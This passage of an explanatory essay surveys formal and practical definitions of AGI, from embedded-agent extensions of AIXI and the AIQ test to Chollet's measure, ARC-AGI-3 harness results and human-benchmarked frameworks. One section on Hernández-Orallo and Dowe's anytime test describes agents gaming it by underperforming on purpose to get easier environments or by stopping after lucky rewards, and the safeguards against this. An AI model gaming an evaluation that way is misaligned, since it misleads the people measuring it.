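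They also prove that joint AIXI, with normalisation, learns to predict any deterministic computable environment that keeps responding, even if an adversary chooses the actions. The probability it gives to the true next observation and reward approaches 1. Solomonoff's method can give the possible next symbols probabilities that add up to less than 1, and normalisation rescales them to add up to exactly 1.

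The two theorems together show that joint AIXI fails in the copying environment because it keeps leaving probability for no reward arriving at all. Rescaling fixes the failure in the long run, so the agent must eventually stop expecting the wrong reward. Suppose it gives the correct reward a probability of 0.7 and the wrong one 0.001, with the remaining 0.299 missing. Rescaling raises the probability of the correct reward to 0.7/0.701, or more than 0.998. Martin and colleagues interpret the missing probability to mean that the agent keeps expecting to die. Rescaling removes that probability, so a normalised agent would need an explicit death state to represent dying.

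The positive result covers only deterministic environments. Wyeth and Hutter think it probably doesn't extend to random ones, but this is an open question. They conclude that Hutter was justified in originally treating actions separately, because it is difficult to prove anything about joint AIXI.

### Reflective oracles

A reflective oracle, the hypothetical device that AIQI also needs, lets an agent and its hypotheses have the same computing power. Suppose a program queries the oracle about whether it is more likely than not to print A, then does the opposite. Any fixed answer would be wrong, because the program would never print A if the answer were always yes and would always print A if it were always no. A reflective oracle may answer at random when the probability is exactly one half. If it answers yes half the time, the program prints A half the time, and there is no contradiction.

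Wyeth and colleagues use this device to build a set of strategies that contains every computable strategy and the best replies to beliefs about the set. In matching pennies, two players who know the rules and care almost entirely about the current round end up choosing heads or tails with nearly equal probability. Players who don't know the game can use Thompson sampling, which acts on one randomly picked hypothesis at a time. The probability that each player's strategy is within any chosen margin of the best reply then approaches 1.

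Some reflective oracles are computable in the limit, so these agents are too. Wyeth and Hutter note that nobody has shown that exact AIXI is computable in the limit, even though this is a weak requirement.

All the players must also use the same oracle. Many reflective oracles exist, and they can give different answers about programs that never finish, so choosing one is another arbitrary choice, like picking a universal machine. Wyeth and colleagues admit the assumption of a shared oracle is hard to justify for real players. They suggest it may suit members of a common culture, or the parts of a single mind. The assumption is more reasonable for one agent predicting itself, because that agent needs only its own oracle.

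### Agents that predict themselves

Self-AIXI, which Catt, Grau-Moya and colleagues introduced in *Self-Predictive Universal AI*, keeps one set of beliefs about its environment and another about its own policy. It chooses the action that looks best given how it predicts it will act later. The proof that its performance approaches AIXI's requires, among other things, that the agent's real policy be one of those it considers. Catt and colleagues gave no example of this, but Wyeth and colleagues later supplied one using a reflective oracle.

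The other condition is that the agent makes sensible predictions about what it would do after actions it never takes. Wyeth objects that this comes close to assuming the conclusion, and gives the example of an agent that could swim from its island to a better one. Staying is worth 0.5, arriving is worth 1 and drowning is worth 0. The agent is an excellent swimmer, but it thinks there is a 60% chance that it would choose to sink once in the water. It therefore values jumping in at only 0.4, so it stays and never finds out that it would have swum.

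Kim and Lee remove this condition by making Self-AIXI occasionally act at random. They prove that the agent eventually comes as close to optimal as its designer chooses, but the proof still requires the agent's real policy to be among those it considers. Random actions eventually lead the agent to try things it would otherwise avoid, though some of these may harm it.

Wyeth's own proposal, self-reflective AIXI, uses a reflective oracle to predict actions and observations together. It can learn that radiation will change its actions, because it predicts its future behaviour instead of assuming control over it. But this also allows the swimmer's self-doubt, since an agent that predicts its own actions may distrust itself for no good reason. An agent that plans all its future actions has the opposite problem and trusts itself even when it shouldn't. Wyeth offered a theorem that enough initial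 self-trust leads to nearly optimal behaviour, but later marked the proof as broken and now doubts the theorem as stated.

### Cooperation between similar agents

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, by Alexander Meulemans and colleagues, applies self-prediction to groups of agents. Each agent's hypotheses describe whole universes that include the agent itself, so its own behaviour is evidence about how similar agents will behave. Universes that contain similar agents have shorter programs, because one piece of code can describe what the agents share. An agent that prefers simple universes therefore expects others to resemble it.

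An agent's belief that its opponent will choose as it does can change its best choice in the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose mutual cooperation gives each player 3 and mutual defection gives each 1, while a player who defects against a cooperator gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. If the agent thinks its opponent will make the same choice with probability p, cooperating has an expected payoff of 3p and defecting has an expected payoff of p + 5(1 − p). Cooperating is better if p is above 5/7, or about 0.71, and p is close to 1 against an exact copy.

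This reasoning follows evidential decision theory, which recommends the action that would be the best news about the world. Causal decision theory counts only an action's effects, so it recommends defecting even against a copy, because one player's choice does not cause the other's. Meulemans and colleagues argue that evidential reasoning is rational for embedded agents, but philosophers still dispute this.

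They prove that if the true universe is among the agents' hypotheses, the agents' behaviour approaches one in which each agent does nearly the best it can according to its own beliefs, though those beliefs can still be wrong about actions no agent tries. To show that this condition can be met, they prove that a "Reflective Universal Inductor" exists. This is an idealised predictor that can reason about universes containing agents that use the same predictor. It is an alternative to the reflective oracle, but is just as far from a design for a machine. One practical attraction of the approach is that AI agents built on language models also use a single model to predict both their own actions and their inputs.

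### More radical proposals

Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring went further in 2012 with "space-time embedded intelligence". In their most extreme version, the agent is just a group of bits on the tape of the machine that computes the universe. The universe can change any of those bits, so the anvil and the radiation need no special treatment. Wyeth and Hutter accept that this captures all the problems of embedded agents, but they doubt it is a useful theory of intelligence, because it assumes so little. It does not separate the agent's choices from the rest of physics.

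Vanessa Kosoy's infra-Bayesian physicalism (2021) gives the agent a range of probability assignments instead of a single one. Its hypotheses are about which computations the universe is running, including the agent's own. The theory drops most of the AIXI framework, so results about AIXI do not automatically apply to it.

### Which objections remain

Nate Soares, another MIRI researcher, illustrated the critics' case with a game called Heating Up. An agent may take one prize from a box, or crack a code and take all ten. Cracking the code takes so much computation that the agent's hardware heats up, and a thermometer destroys the prizes if it detects the heat. Soares argued that AIXI could not handle this game, because it doesn't model its actions as being computed by hardware.

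Wyeth replies that if an approximation of AIXI chooses which calculations to run, running one is an action like any other, and the agent would learn from experience that long calculations produce heat. If it cannot control its calculations, it cannot win the game however well it understands itself. This answers Soares's example, but the part of the system that chooses the calculations also runs on hardware and gives off heat, and the theory does not describe that part.

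Wyeth concedes the wider objection that every agent in a universe with limited computing power is itself limited, so a theory of unlimited embedded agents might turn out to be a "theory of nothing". Wyeth also points out that the full theory of embedded agents the critics want would have to identify something like the best program for a given machine, which is the aim of bounded optimality. Even an approximate solution would more or less solve AI. This difficulty explains why nobody has such a theory, but it doesn't make AIXI a substitute for one.

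Self-improvement is the largest gap. Wyeth and Hutter say it is unclear how even the version of AIXI with a reflective oracle would treat self-improvement. AIXI has unlimited computing power, so a calculator, a notepad or a faster chip would not help it think. Because extra computing power has no value to AIXI, the theory cannot explain when a real machine would try to get more, or how much more capable it would become.

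## Turning the definition into a test that machines can take

Legg and Hutter wrote in 2007 that a definition of intelligence should ideally be "practically realisable as an effective intelligence test". Nobody can calculate their score exactly, but a test can estimate it by sampling environments at random and averaging the agent's results, much as a poll samples voters.

### Sampling environments

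Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, turned this idea into the Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient (AIQ) test:

1. Choose a reference machine.
2. String random symbols together until they form a complete program, and use that program as an environment.
3. Let the agent interact with the program for a fixed number of steps, and record the rewards.
4. Repeat this with thousands of programs and average the results.

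The average needs no simplicity weights, because random sampling already produces short programs more often, in the right proportion, so the tester never has to calculate a Kolmogorov complexity. Unlike in the Legg–Hutter score, an environment gets weight from every program that produces it, not just the shortest.

For the reference machine, Legg and Veness chose BF, a tiny programming language with eight symbols for operations such as moving along a tape, adding one to a cell and repeating a loop. They added a ninth that writes a random symbol, so that some environments would be unpredictable. Some programs never finish, so they discarded any that needed more than 1,000 computation steps in a single round. They also dropped discounting, because it gives the least weight to the late rounds, when the agent has learned the most. AIQ therefore estimates a close variant of the Legg–Hutter score.

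A lucky draw of easy programs could still distort a comparison. Legg and Veness reduced this risk by giving both agents the same programs and running each program twice, the second time with gains and losses swapped. The swap also gives a randomly acting agent an expected score of zero.

They tested six agents, listed here from the lowest score to the highest:

- Random picks any action.
- Freq usually picks the action with the best average reward so far and ignores its observations.
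- Q(0) is a basic form of Q-learning, which keeps a table of how well each action tends to turn out in each situation.
- Q(λ) also gives earlier actions some of the credit for a later reward.
- HLQ(λ) does the same and adjusts its own learning rate.
- MC-AIXI is the working approximation of AIXI that also learned a simple Pac-Man.

This is the order that Legg and Veness expected. It comes from runs of 100,000 steps per program, with 10,000 programs for every agent except MC-AIXI, which was too slow to test on that many. In shorter runs all the learning agents scored lower, and MC-AIXI fell in the ranking because its complex model takes a long time to learn. Small changes to BF, such as using more symbols or swapping the order of reward and observation, made no real difference.

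The results show that the procedure works, but they are weak evidence that it measures general intelligence. The agents were all fairly simple, and Legg and Veness used only one reference machine, which they call "one data point". They also acknowledge that no experiment can prove an intelligence test correct.

Vadinský (2018) reran the AIQ test in *Towards General Evaluation of Intelligent Systems*. Four of the agents scored much as before, but MC-AIXI's values differed. Changing the number of available actions also had some effect, which Legg and Veness had not found. Vadinský considered the test reliable overall but sensitive to its settings and to the reference machine. In a review from the same year, *An Overview of Approaches Evaluating Intelligence of Artificial Systems*, Vadinský still judged AIQ the most suitable practical test then available.

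People cannot take the test in this form. It involves 10,000 programs run for 100,000 steps each, or a billion steps in total. Someone who took one action every second, without sleeping, would need about 32 years.

### A test that adapts to the examinee

In *Measuring universal intelligence*, Hernández-Orallo and Dowe (2010) had already designed a test that could suit both people and very fast programs. They call it an "anytime" test because the examiner can stop it at any moment and get an estimate of intelligence, which improves the longer the test runs.

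The test begins with the simplest environments. The first lasts one microsecond, and each new one lasts 50% longer than the one before. After 34 environments, the test has taken about two seconds, and the next environment lasts about one second. The test also adjusts the complexity to the examinee's results. Rewards run from −1 to 1, and an average reward of 0.4 raises the complexity of the next environment by 20%, while −0.4 lowers it by 20%.

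Hernández-Orallo and Dowe had to guard against several ways of cheating. An agent could act at random until it got lucky and then stop to protect its good average. They therefore count fewer of its rewards the longer it stays idle. If it takes ten actions in the first 10 seconds of a 100-second environment and then stops, only its first reward counts. An agent could also do badly on purpose so that the test gives it easy environments again, but a large drop in complexity requires large negative rewards, which lower its score.

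They also restrict the environments. An agent that acts at random must average zero reward, and the agent must always be able to affect its later rewards, which rules out the traps that trouble theories of optimal behaviour. These restrictions make results easier to compare, but they also mean the test doesn't measure whether an agent avoids irreversible mistakes.

### Twenty people and a simple program

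In *Comparing humans and AI agents*, Insa-Cabrera, Dowe and colleagues (2011) gave a simplified version of this test to 20 people and to Q-learning. They fixed the environments in advance instead of adapting them. Each environment was a network of three to nine cells. Two characters, Good and Evil, moved between cells by repeating a hidden list of moves. Good left positive rewards in the cells it visited, and Evil left negative ones. The player could see both characters but had to work out which was which and where Good would go next. The symbols had no obvious meaning, so people couldn't use prior knowledge to recognise Evil.

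The whole test had seven environments and 350 steps. The 20 people, who were PhD students and staff from a university department, averaged a reward of 0.237, and Q-learning averaged 0.259. The difference was well within what chance would produce.

Insa-Cabrera and colleagues had helped Q-learning by trying 400 combinations of settings for it on random environments and keeping a good one. With only 20 people, the experiment also couldn't rule out a modest difference in either direction. But hardly anyone thinks that a university lecturer is about as intelligent as Q-learning, which stores what it learns in a small table of numbers, so a test of general intelligence should have separated them easily.

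Insa-Cabrera and colleagues themselves concluded that the test was probably not general enough, since they did not consider Q-learning very intelligent. They blamed the practice of favouring simple environments, which leaves little room for rich interaction, dealing with others or building on earlier knowledge. Legg and Veness suspect that the environments contained simple random patterns, which suit algorithms better than people.

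A defender of the Legg–Hutter score can answer that this experiment did not test the score, because Insa-Cabrera and colleagues did not generate their environments with a universal machine. A defender could also accept the result, since Legg and Hutter had themselves wondered whether people would outscore the learning algorithms of 2007. People may be poor at finding abstract patterns without familiar content. If so, the score measures a real ability, but one that is different from what most people mean by general intelligence.

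### Chollet's alternative

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet proposes measuring how efficiently a system learns. He argues that high skill at a known task is weak evidence of intelligence, because developers can produce it with built-in knowledge or huge amounts of practice. OpenAI Five, a program that played the video game Dota 2, beat top human players after 45,000 years' worth of practice. When OpenAI let the public play against it, ordinary players took only days to find reliable ways to win.

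Chollet defines intelligence over a chosen range of tasks. Each task contributes:

value of the task × skill reached × generalisation difficulty ÷ (prior knowledge + experience)

The formula averages this over the ways training might go and then over the tasks. Chollet measures the last three quantities against the shortest program that does the task well enough:

- Prior knowledge is the share of that program's information that the system has before training.
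- Experience is the relevant new information that the system receives during training. A slow learner that needs to see the same thing several times accumulates more of it.
- Generalisation difficulty is the share that the system would still be missing if it had its initial knowledge and the simplest program that handles the training examples.

Suppose two systems reach the same skill at a task with a generalisation difficulty of 0.6, and both start with prior knowledge of 0.1. One needs experience of 0.2, so its ratio is 0.6 ÷ (0.1 + 0.2) = 2. The other needs experience of 0.5, so its ratio is 0.6 ÷ (0.1 + 0.5) = 1. The first system counts as twice as intelligent on this task because it needed less experience.

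Chollet rejects Legg and Hutter's aim of putting every possible agent on one absolute scale. He argues that human intelligence is specialised, much as human bodies can climb Everest but cannot survive on Venus. For example, people are good at finding the shortest route through a few points on a map, but when asked for the longest route, they do worse than one of the simplest rules a programmer could write. Chollet concludes that a measure of intelligence must specify the range of tasks it covers, and that the tasks people care about are the only range we can sensibly assess at present.

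Chollet's formula shares some weaknesses with the Legg–Hutter score. It uses Kolmogorov complexity, so nobody can compute it and it depends on the choice of universal machine. Someone also has to choose the tasks, their values and the level of skill that counts as success, though these choices are easier to see and argue about than the choice of machine. Chollet doesn't present the formula as the only correct definition. He left out computing time and energy but noted that others could add them.

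Equating intelligence with efficient learning also means, oddly, that a system gets almost no credit for a task it could already do before training, however hard the task is. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a reply written as a dialogue, doubts that the everyday idea of intelligence reduces to efficient learning, though it accepts that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence. *On the Definition of Intelligence* (Ng, 2025) separates intelligence from learning efficiency, so a system can be highly intelligent but slow to learn.

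### From puzzles to games

Chollet built a set of puzzles, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), to put his ideas into practice. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The puzzles require no language or schooling, only the basic knowledge of objects, goals, small numbers and simple geometry that psychologists think people are born with.

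The puzzles are now called ARC-AGI-1, and the ARC Prize Foundation has since produced two successors. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), two people who tried the private ARC-AGI-1 puzzles scored 97% and 98%. For ARC-AGI-2, between two and ten members of the public tried each puzzle, and the organisers kept only the puzzles that at least two of them solved. Every puzzle can therefore be solved by some people, but a typical person may not be able to solve them all.

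AI systems improved quickly. When ARC Prize reviewed its 2025 contest, the best commercial model, Anthropic's Opus 4.5, had reached 37.6% on ARC-AGI-2. A system that the company Poetiq built around Google's Gemini 3 Pro had reached 54%, at about 14 times Opus 4.5's cost per puzzle.

ARC-AGI-3 replaced the puzzles with small games that come without instructions, so the player has to explore, work out the goal and plan how to reach it. Early scores were close to zero. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reported 0.43% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Anthropic's Opus 4.7.

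Part of the problem was the harness, the software that connects a model to the test and controls what it remembers. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) described two settings used with its model GPT-5.6 Sol. One kept the model's reasoning between moves, and the other condensed long histories to fit in its context. In one game, no leading model had got past the first level with the official harness, but GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels with the two settings enabled.

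On 3 September 2026, as Buntz (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark*, reported, OpenAI's next model had two very different scores. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives a best result of 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter, which uses OpenAI's own memory features. These two figures come from different settings for how much the model reasons. The full results are:

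| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra did better at the lowest setting with the adapter than at the highest setting without the adapter. The adapter run that scored 99.9% cost about $19,000, compared with $26,000 for the best standard run.

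### What the two scores measure

The standard harness lets Astra keep only its written notes from one move to the next, while the adapter also preserves its hidden reasoning. The standard score therefore depends heavily on how well the model writes notes to itself. In the formal theory, a model that loses part of its memory between moves follows a different policy from one that keeps it, so each combination of model and harness is a separate agent with its own score.

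The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* criticised OpenAI for relying on the higher score. The standard harness has the advantage of testing every company's model under the same conditions. But the human players kept their memories between moves, so the adapter is closer to the conditions they had, and it supplies general memory features, not solutions to the games. The higher score is therefore better evidence of what Astra can learn to do, though the lower one is more useful for comparing models under a shared restriction.

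Other surrounding software can make just as large a difference. NVIDIA reported that its AVO agent system raised Claude Opus 5's score on ARC-AGI-3 from about 30% to 100%. If such a system contained knowledge about the games, the score would reflect skill that the developers had built in, which is the problem Chollet warned about. Readers therefore need to know what the developers put into the system.

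ARC-AGI-3 also counts actions, which brings it closer to Chollet's idea of experience. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public and took the median number of actions among those who completed each level. With the adapter and maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the median on 96% of levels. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than AI, but says that Astra has surpassed human parity on this measure.

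The count leaves out everything Astra learned before the test. Chollet's formula divides by all relevant prior knowledge, and nobody knows how to measure what a large language model learned in training. He advised against using such a test on systems with more built-in knowledge than people have, which might exclude every large language model if applied strictly. ARC-AGI-3 therefore shows that Astra learns new games quickly, but it doesn't give Astra's score on Chollet's formula.

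ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. It does not claim that Astra meets this definition, because the games are small and predictable and have fixed goals, unlike most of the real world.

### AGI relative to a mix of tasks

Any of these tests has to specify what the agent will face and what resources it may use. *The Relativity of AGI* (Majumdar, 2026) builds this into the definition, under which a system is an AGI only relative to a set of tasks, the frequency of each task, a measure of performance, and a budget for resources such as computing time, memory and tools. Astra's two scores show why the budget matters, since only the available memory differed while the games and the model stayed the same.

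Majumdar then lists nine requirements. The central one, breadth, requires the system to perform well enough on a large enough share of tasks drawn from the distribution. The others cover learning within a task, carrying knowledge over to new tasks, combining skills, coping with small changes, pursuing goals, using tools, judging its own chances of success and obeying constraints.

A system can meet the breadth requirement for one distribution of tasks and fail it for another. Suppose the required success rate is 95%, and an AI assistant handles every office task well except tax questions about foreign pensions. It passes with a success rate of 99% at a firm where these questions make up 1% of its work, but fails with 90% at a firm where they make up 10%. Majumdar uses the term "cliff set" for tasks like these, on which performance drops sharply and which a small change in the distribution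 can make prominent.

This is a useful warning, but Majumdar overstates it. Majumdar claims that an arbitrarily small change in the distribution can make a system fail, but the paper's theorem requires a change larger than the permitted failure rate, which is 5% in this example. The assistant initially fails 1% of the time, so the share of pension questions would have to rise by more than four percentage points. An arbitrarily small change is enough only if the system is already at the limit. A related theorem, on coping with altered tasks, has a similar flaw, because its proof works only if the definition permits no failures.

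### Whether anyone can certify it

Majumdar's strongest claim is that no program can correctly classify every system as an AGI or not, even when the tasks, the distribution, the performance measure and the budget are fixed. The argument uses Rice's theorem, a result from the 1950s which states that no program can decide, for every program, whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do.

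A program could first run some unrelated calculation and then, only if the calculation finishes, behave like an excellent agent. Another program that could always tell whether such a program is an AGI would also solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

However, Majumdar's agents have limited budgets. If an agent has to answer within a minute, an examiner can run it for a minute and see whether it does. With a finite list of tasks, each of limited length, a program could in principle simulate them all and calculate the agent's success rate, though this would usually take far too long to be practical. Rice's theorem applies to programs that may run forever, so it doesn't establish the result for Majumdar's agents.

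Even for agents without a time limit, the theorem rules out only a procedure that gives the right answer in every case. Someone might still prove the property for a particular system, just as mathematicians proved the fifth Busy Beaver value although no program can calculate every Busy Beaver value.

Most decisions about technology don't require proof. If a system passes all 300 tasks drawn independently from the distribution, we can be about 95% confident that its failure rate is below 1%. This test doesn't require access to the system's code. A sample can't settle cases extremely close to the limit, such as whether a failure rate is 4.99% or 5.01%, but that difference rarely matters.

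Majumdar also argues that a self-improving AI cannot rely on certifying that it, or its successor, is an AGI. This would be a serious obstacle if each step of self-improvement needed a certificate that is never wrong. But a developer, or an AI system doing the developer's job, could proceed on good evidence that the new version is better than the old one.

Statistical evidence can also allow for a change in the mix of tasks. If the failure rate is below 1% and no more than two percentage points of the mix change, the new failure rate will still be below 3%. But it is hard to know how much the mix will change, especially when people start giving a system work that nobody tested it on.

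Rare failures are harder to find. If a system fails on one task in 10,000, a test of 1,000 random tasks has about a 90% chance of missing the problem. The test would need about 30,000 tasks to have a 95% chance of catching even one failure. A failure this rare hardly matters in an assistant that drafts emails, but in a system that controls a power grid it could matter more than the other 9,999 results. The examiner of such a system would have to search for dangerous cases deliberately instead of relying on a random sample.

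## Using human ability as the yardstick

Most working definitions of AGI replace all computable environments with the things people can do. This makes testing easier, because researchers can give people and machines the same tasks, and it keeps the focus on tasks that people care about. Genewein and colleagues suggest that anyone who finds the full range of computable tasks too broad could restrict it to tasks of current and future human interest, but they warn that a strict restriction would invalidate many of AIXI's optimality guarantees.

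Shane Legg has worked on both kinds of definition. In 2001, he suggested the term "artificial general intelligence" for a book by the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, unaware that Mark Gubrud had used it in a 1997 paper on military technology. Legg meant a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people can typically do. *Position* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein et al., 2023), which Legg co-wrote, points out that this definition leaves open which tasks and which people. A tester also has to decide which tools the machine and the people may use and how to combine the scores.

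### Economically valuable work

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Many people want to know whether machines can do their jobs, and this definition addresses that. But "most" could refer to jobs, hours or wages. Suppose office work takes up 45% of a country's working hours and earns 60% of its wages. A system that beats people at all office work and nothing else outperforms them at most work measured by wages, but not measured by hours.

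A definition based on economically valuable work also depends on prices. If software can do an office task for almost nothing, the task's market value may collapse, and so may its share of all such work. The same system could then meet the definition at one year's prices but not at another's.

Morris and colleagues object that creativity and emotional intelligence may have no well-defined economic value. They also think a definition should concern what a system can do, since laws or public opinion might keep a capable system out of a job. *Unsocial Intelligence* (Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart, 2024) adds that measuring intelligence by economic value assumes that other work matters less. Unpaid care for a relative would not count, for example, although the same care from a paid nurse would.

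OpenAI now puts less weight on the term "AGI". According to heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026), the principles that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, published that year focus more on the present than the company's charter did.

### Levels of skill

Morris and colleagues, all at Google DeepMind, replaced the single threshold with a scale. Above "No AI", it has five levels:

- Emerging: equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person.
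- Competent: at least as good as the median skilled adult.
- Expert: at least as good as the 90th percentile of skilled adults.
- Exceptional: at least as good as the 99th percentile.
- Superhuman: better than everyone.

"Levels of AGI" rates narrow and general systems separately. It rates Deep Blue as an Exceptional narrow system. To count as a Competent AGI, a general system must reach the Competent level on most cognitive tasks. The chatbots of September 2023 reached that level on only a few, such as writing short essays, so the paper rates them as Emerging.

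Morris and colleagues compare AI with skilled adults, which makes Competent AGI more demanding than it sounds. Suppose 1% of adults can read Hungarian, and an AI translates it worse than any of them. The AI outperforms 99% of all adults but none of the skilled ones. Nobody is as good as the median translator, radiologist, tax adviser and programmer all at once. Genewein and colleagues equate their "median human-level" AGI with Competent AGI, but the median person and the median skilled person are very different standards.

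Morris and colleagues do not say which tasks to include or what share of them a system must pass, though they expect the share to be very high but below 100%. They also let the tester decide which tools the human in the comparison may use. For example, they would judge whether a self-driving car is safe enough by comparing it with a driver who has modern safety aids, because that is the realistic alternative.

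They do not require physical tasks, partly because robotics lags behind other AI. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues reply that physical tasks are no harder to test, and that ranking mental work above physical work is a value judgement. Some older proposals did require physical tasks, such as the "coffee test" of Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, in which a machine must enter an average American home and make coffee.

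### A profile with no total

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind and again co-authored by Legg, sets out a more detailed framework. It covers ten faculties: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking), executive functions (such as planning), problem solving and social cognition.

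Burnell and colleagues propose giving the same tasks to an AI system and to a representative sample of adults who have at least finished secondary school. For each of ten faculties, the result is the percentage of people the system outperforms. They don't add the results together or set a pass mark for AGI, but they say that a system that is behind people in any faculty cannot match the generality of human intelligence.

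A system that beats the median in all ten faculties would be far from an average person. If the faculties were independent, only one person in 1,024 would do so. The actual share would be larger, because people who do well in one faculty tend to do well in others. But most people would still fall below the median in at least one.

Burnell and colleagues want to test whole systems, including any built-in tools, because developers often don't disclose how the parts work and may be unable to separate them. They admit that this is like concluding that a person becomes more intelligent when given a calculator. Also, if a system searches the internet during a history test, the test measures how well it searches, not what it remembers. To partly address this, they would give people the same tools.

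The framework does not yet provide a complete set of tests. Burnell and colleagues report large gaps in the tests for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. Their example profiles are hypothetical.

### Ten abilities from intelligence tests

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, give a total score. They define AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". They reject economic definitions, including one that OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly considered, which would count an AI as AGI if it could generate $100 billion in profit. They note that the iPhone has earned billions without being generally intelligent.

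Their list of abilities comes from Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which psychologists built by analysing which test results tend to go together. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) describes a version of the theory with 16 broad abilities. Hendrycks and colleagues leave out six physical or sensory ones and derive ten abilities from the rest. Each is worth ten points, and a system reaches AGI at 100. The tasks include finding a path through a maze, judging whether a video is physically plausible and recalling an address that the user mentioned earlier in the day.

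| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

GPT-5's score of 57 is the most recent that Hendrycks and colleagues list on the project's website. OpenAI has since released much stronger models, so the table shows progress only up to 2025 and is a poor guide to current systems.

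Basing the list on an established theory makes it harder to choose abilities that favour a particular verdict. But *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that the theory doesn't settle how to adapt human tests to machines, how to weight the abilities or how to combine them. Some of the weights are odd. Calculus is worth two points, and moving a pointer quickly, for example to draw circles, is worth one.

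Tests designed for people may also measure something different in a machine. In *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, Khoja and Hiscott (2025) describe a visual IQ test on which leading models scored 15 to 40 points higher when they received the puzzles as text. Much of what looked like weak reasoning on the original version was therefore poor vision.

The zeros for memory storage depend on whether tools count as part of the system. Models can keep long records in their context or search a database, but Hendrycks and colleagues call these workarounds "capability contortions" that hide the lack of a lasting memory. Burnell and colleagues would count a built-in memory tool. This choice can change a score considerably, since memory software alone greatly raised GPT-6 Astra's result on ARC-AGI-3.

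### Averages and weakest links

Adding up the points lets a strength make up for a weakness. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a system could score 90 in total but 0 on memory storage, which would leave it with a kind of amnesia. They recommend publishing the score for each ability alongside the total.

*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (Fourati, 2025) proposes stricter ways of combining the scores. The geometric mean multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root. The harmonic mean divides ten by the sum of 1/score, which penalises a low score more heavily. The strictest rule uses only the lowest score.

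Suppose system A scores 100% on nine abilities and 10% on memory storage, while system B scores 80% on all ten:

| Rule | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 91% | 80% |
| Geometric mean | 79% | 80% |
| Harmonic mean | 53% | 80% |
| Weakest ability | 10% | 80% |

If the pass mark is 75%, system A passes if judged by its average but fails if judged by its weakest ability. The better rule depends on the work. System A would be better at answering unrelated questions, but system B would be better at a job that required remembering last month's decisions.

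Fourati's own measure averages the results of a range of rules, from the ordinary average to the harmonic mean. It gives GPT-5 24%, compared with 58% on Fourati's ordinary average and 0% on the harmonic mean. This avoids choosing one rule, but someone still has to choose the range.

A single zero makes the geometric mean zero, so Fourati replaces GPT-5's zero for memory storage with a tiny positive number, which gives a geometric mean of 16%. Using 1% instead would give about 39%, although nobody would call a system scoring 1% on memory storage much more capable than one scoring zero.

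The weakest-link rule also gives a strange result for people. A deaf professor might score zero for auditory processing, but nobody would conclude that the professor lacks general intelligence. The same objection applies to Hendrycks and colleagues, even though they average the scores, because a total of 100 requires full marks in everything. A lower passing score removes this problem but allows serious weaknesses. In a forecast, Khoja and Hiscott use a total of 95, which a system could reach with only half marks for memory storage.

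The four proposals do as follows on the five tests:

| Test | OpenAI's charter | Morris and colleagues | Burnell and colleagues | Hendrycks and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picks out one object or value | No, "most" is ambiguous | Partly, with exact percentiles but no task list | Partly, with a profile but no pass mark | Mostly, with a pass mark of 100 |
| Survives arbitrary choices | No, hours and wages can disagree | Depends on the tasks and the required share | Depends on the tasks and the sample, but needs no weights between faculties | The total depends on the weights |
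| Operational | No procedure | No benchmark | A procedure, but important tests are missing | Yes, though graders may disagree |
| Applies to a finite machine | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Matches ordinary use | Partly, as it leaves out unpaid abilities | Well, apart from physical tasks | Well | Well, but the bar excludes many people |

All four apply to real machines, which is their main advantage over the Legg–Hutter score. Like that score, they depend on arbitrary choices, but it is much easier to argue about whether calculus deserves two points than about which universal machine to use.

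### Superintelligence and the experts of 2010

Genewein and colleagues also specify that an ASI should reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on a single problem for ten years with the technology and knowledge available in 2010. It should do so for virtually every kind of task, and perhaps ten times faster. At that speed, it would have to do better in one year than 20,000 experts did in ten, which is 200,000 person-years of work.

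Genewein and colleagues limit the experts to the technology of 2010 because better technology makes people more capable, which would keep raising the bar. Experts who could use any technology could in theory build an ASI and let it solve the problem, and no machine could then clearly beat them. Genewein and colleagues assume that experts with 2010 technology could not build an ASI in ten years. The exact year does not matter, and 2005 would serve equally well.

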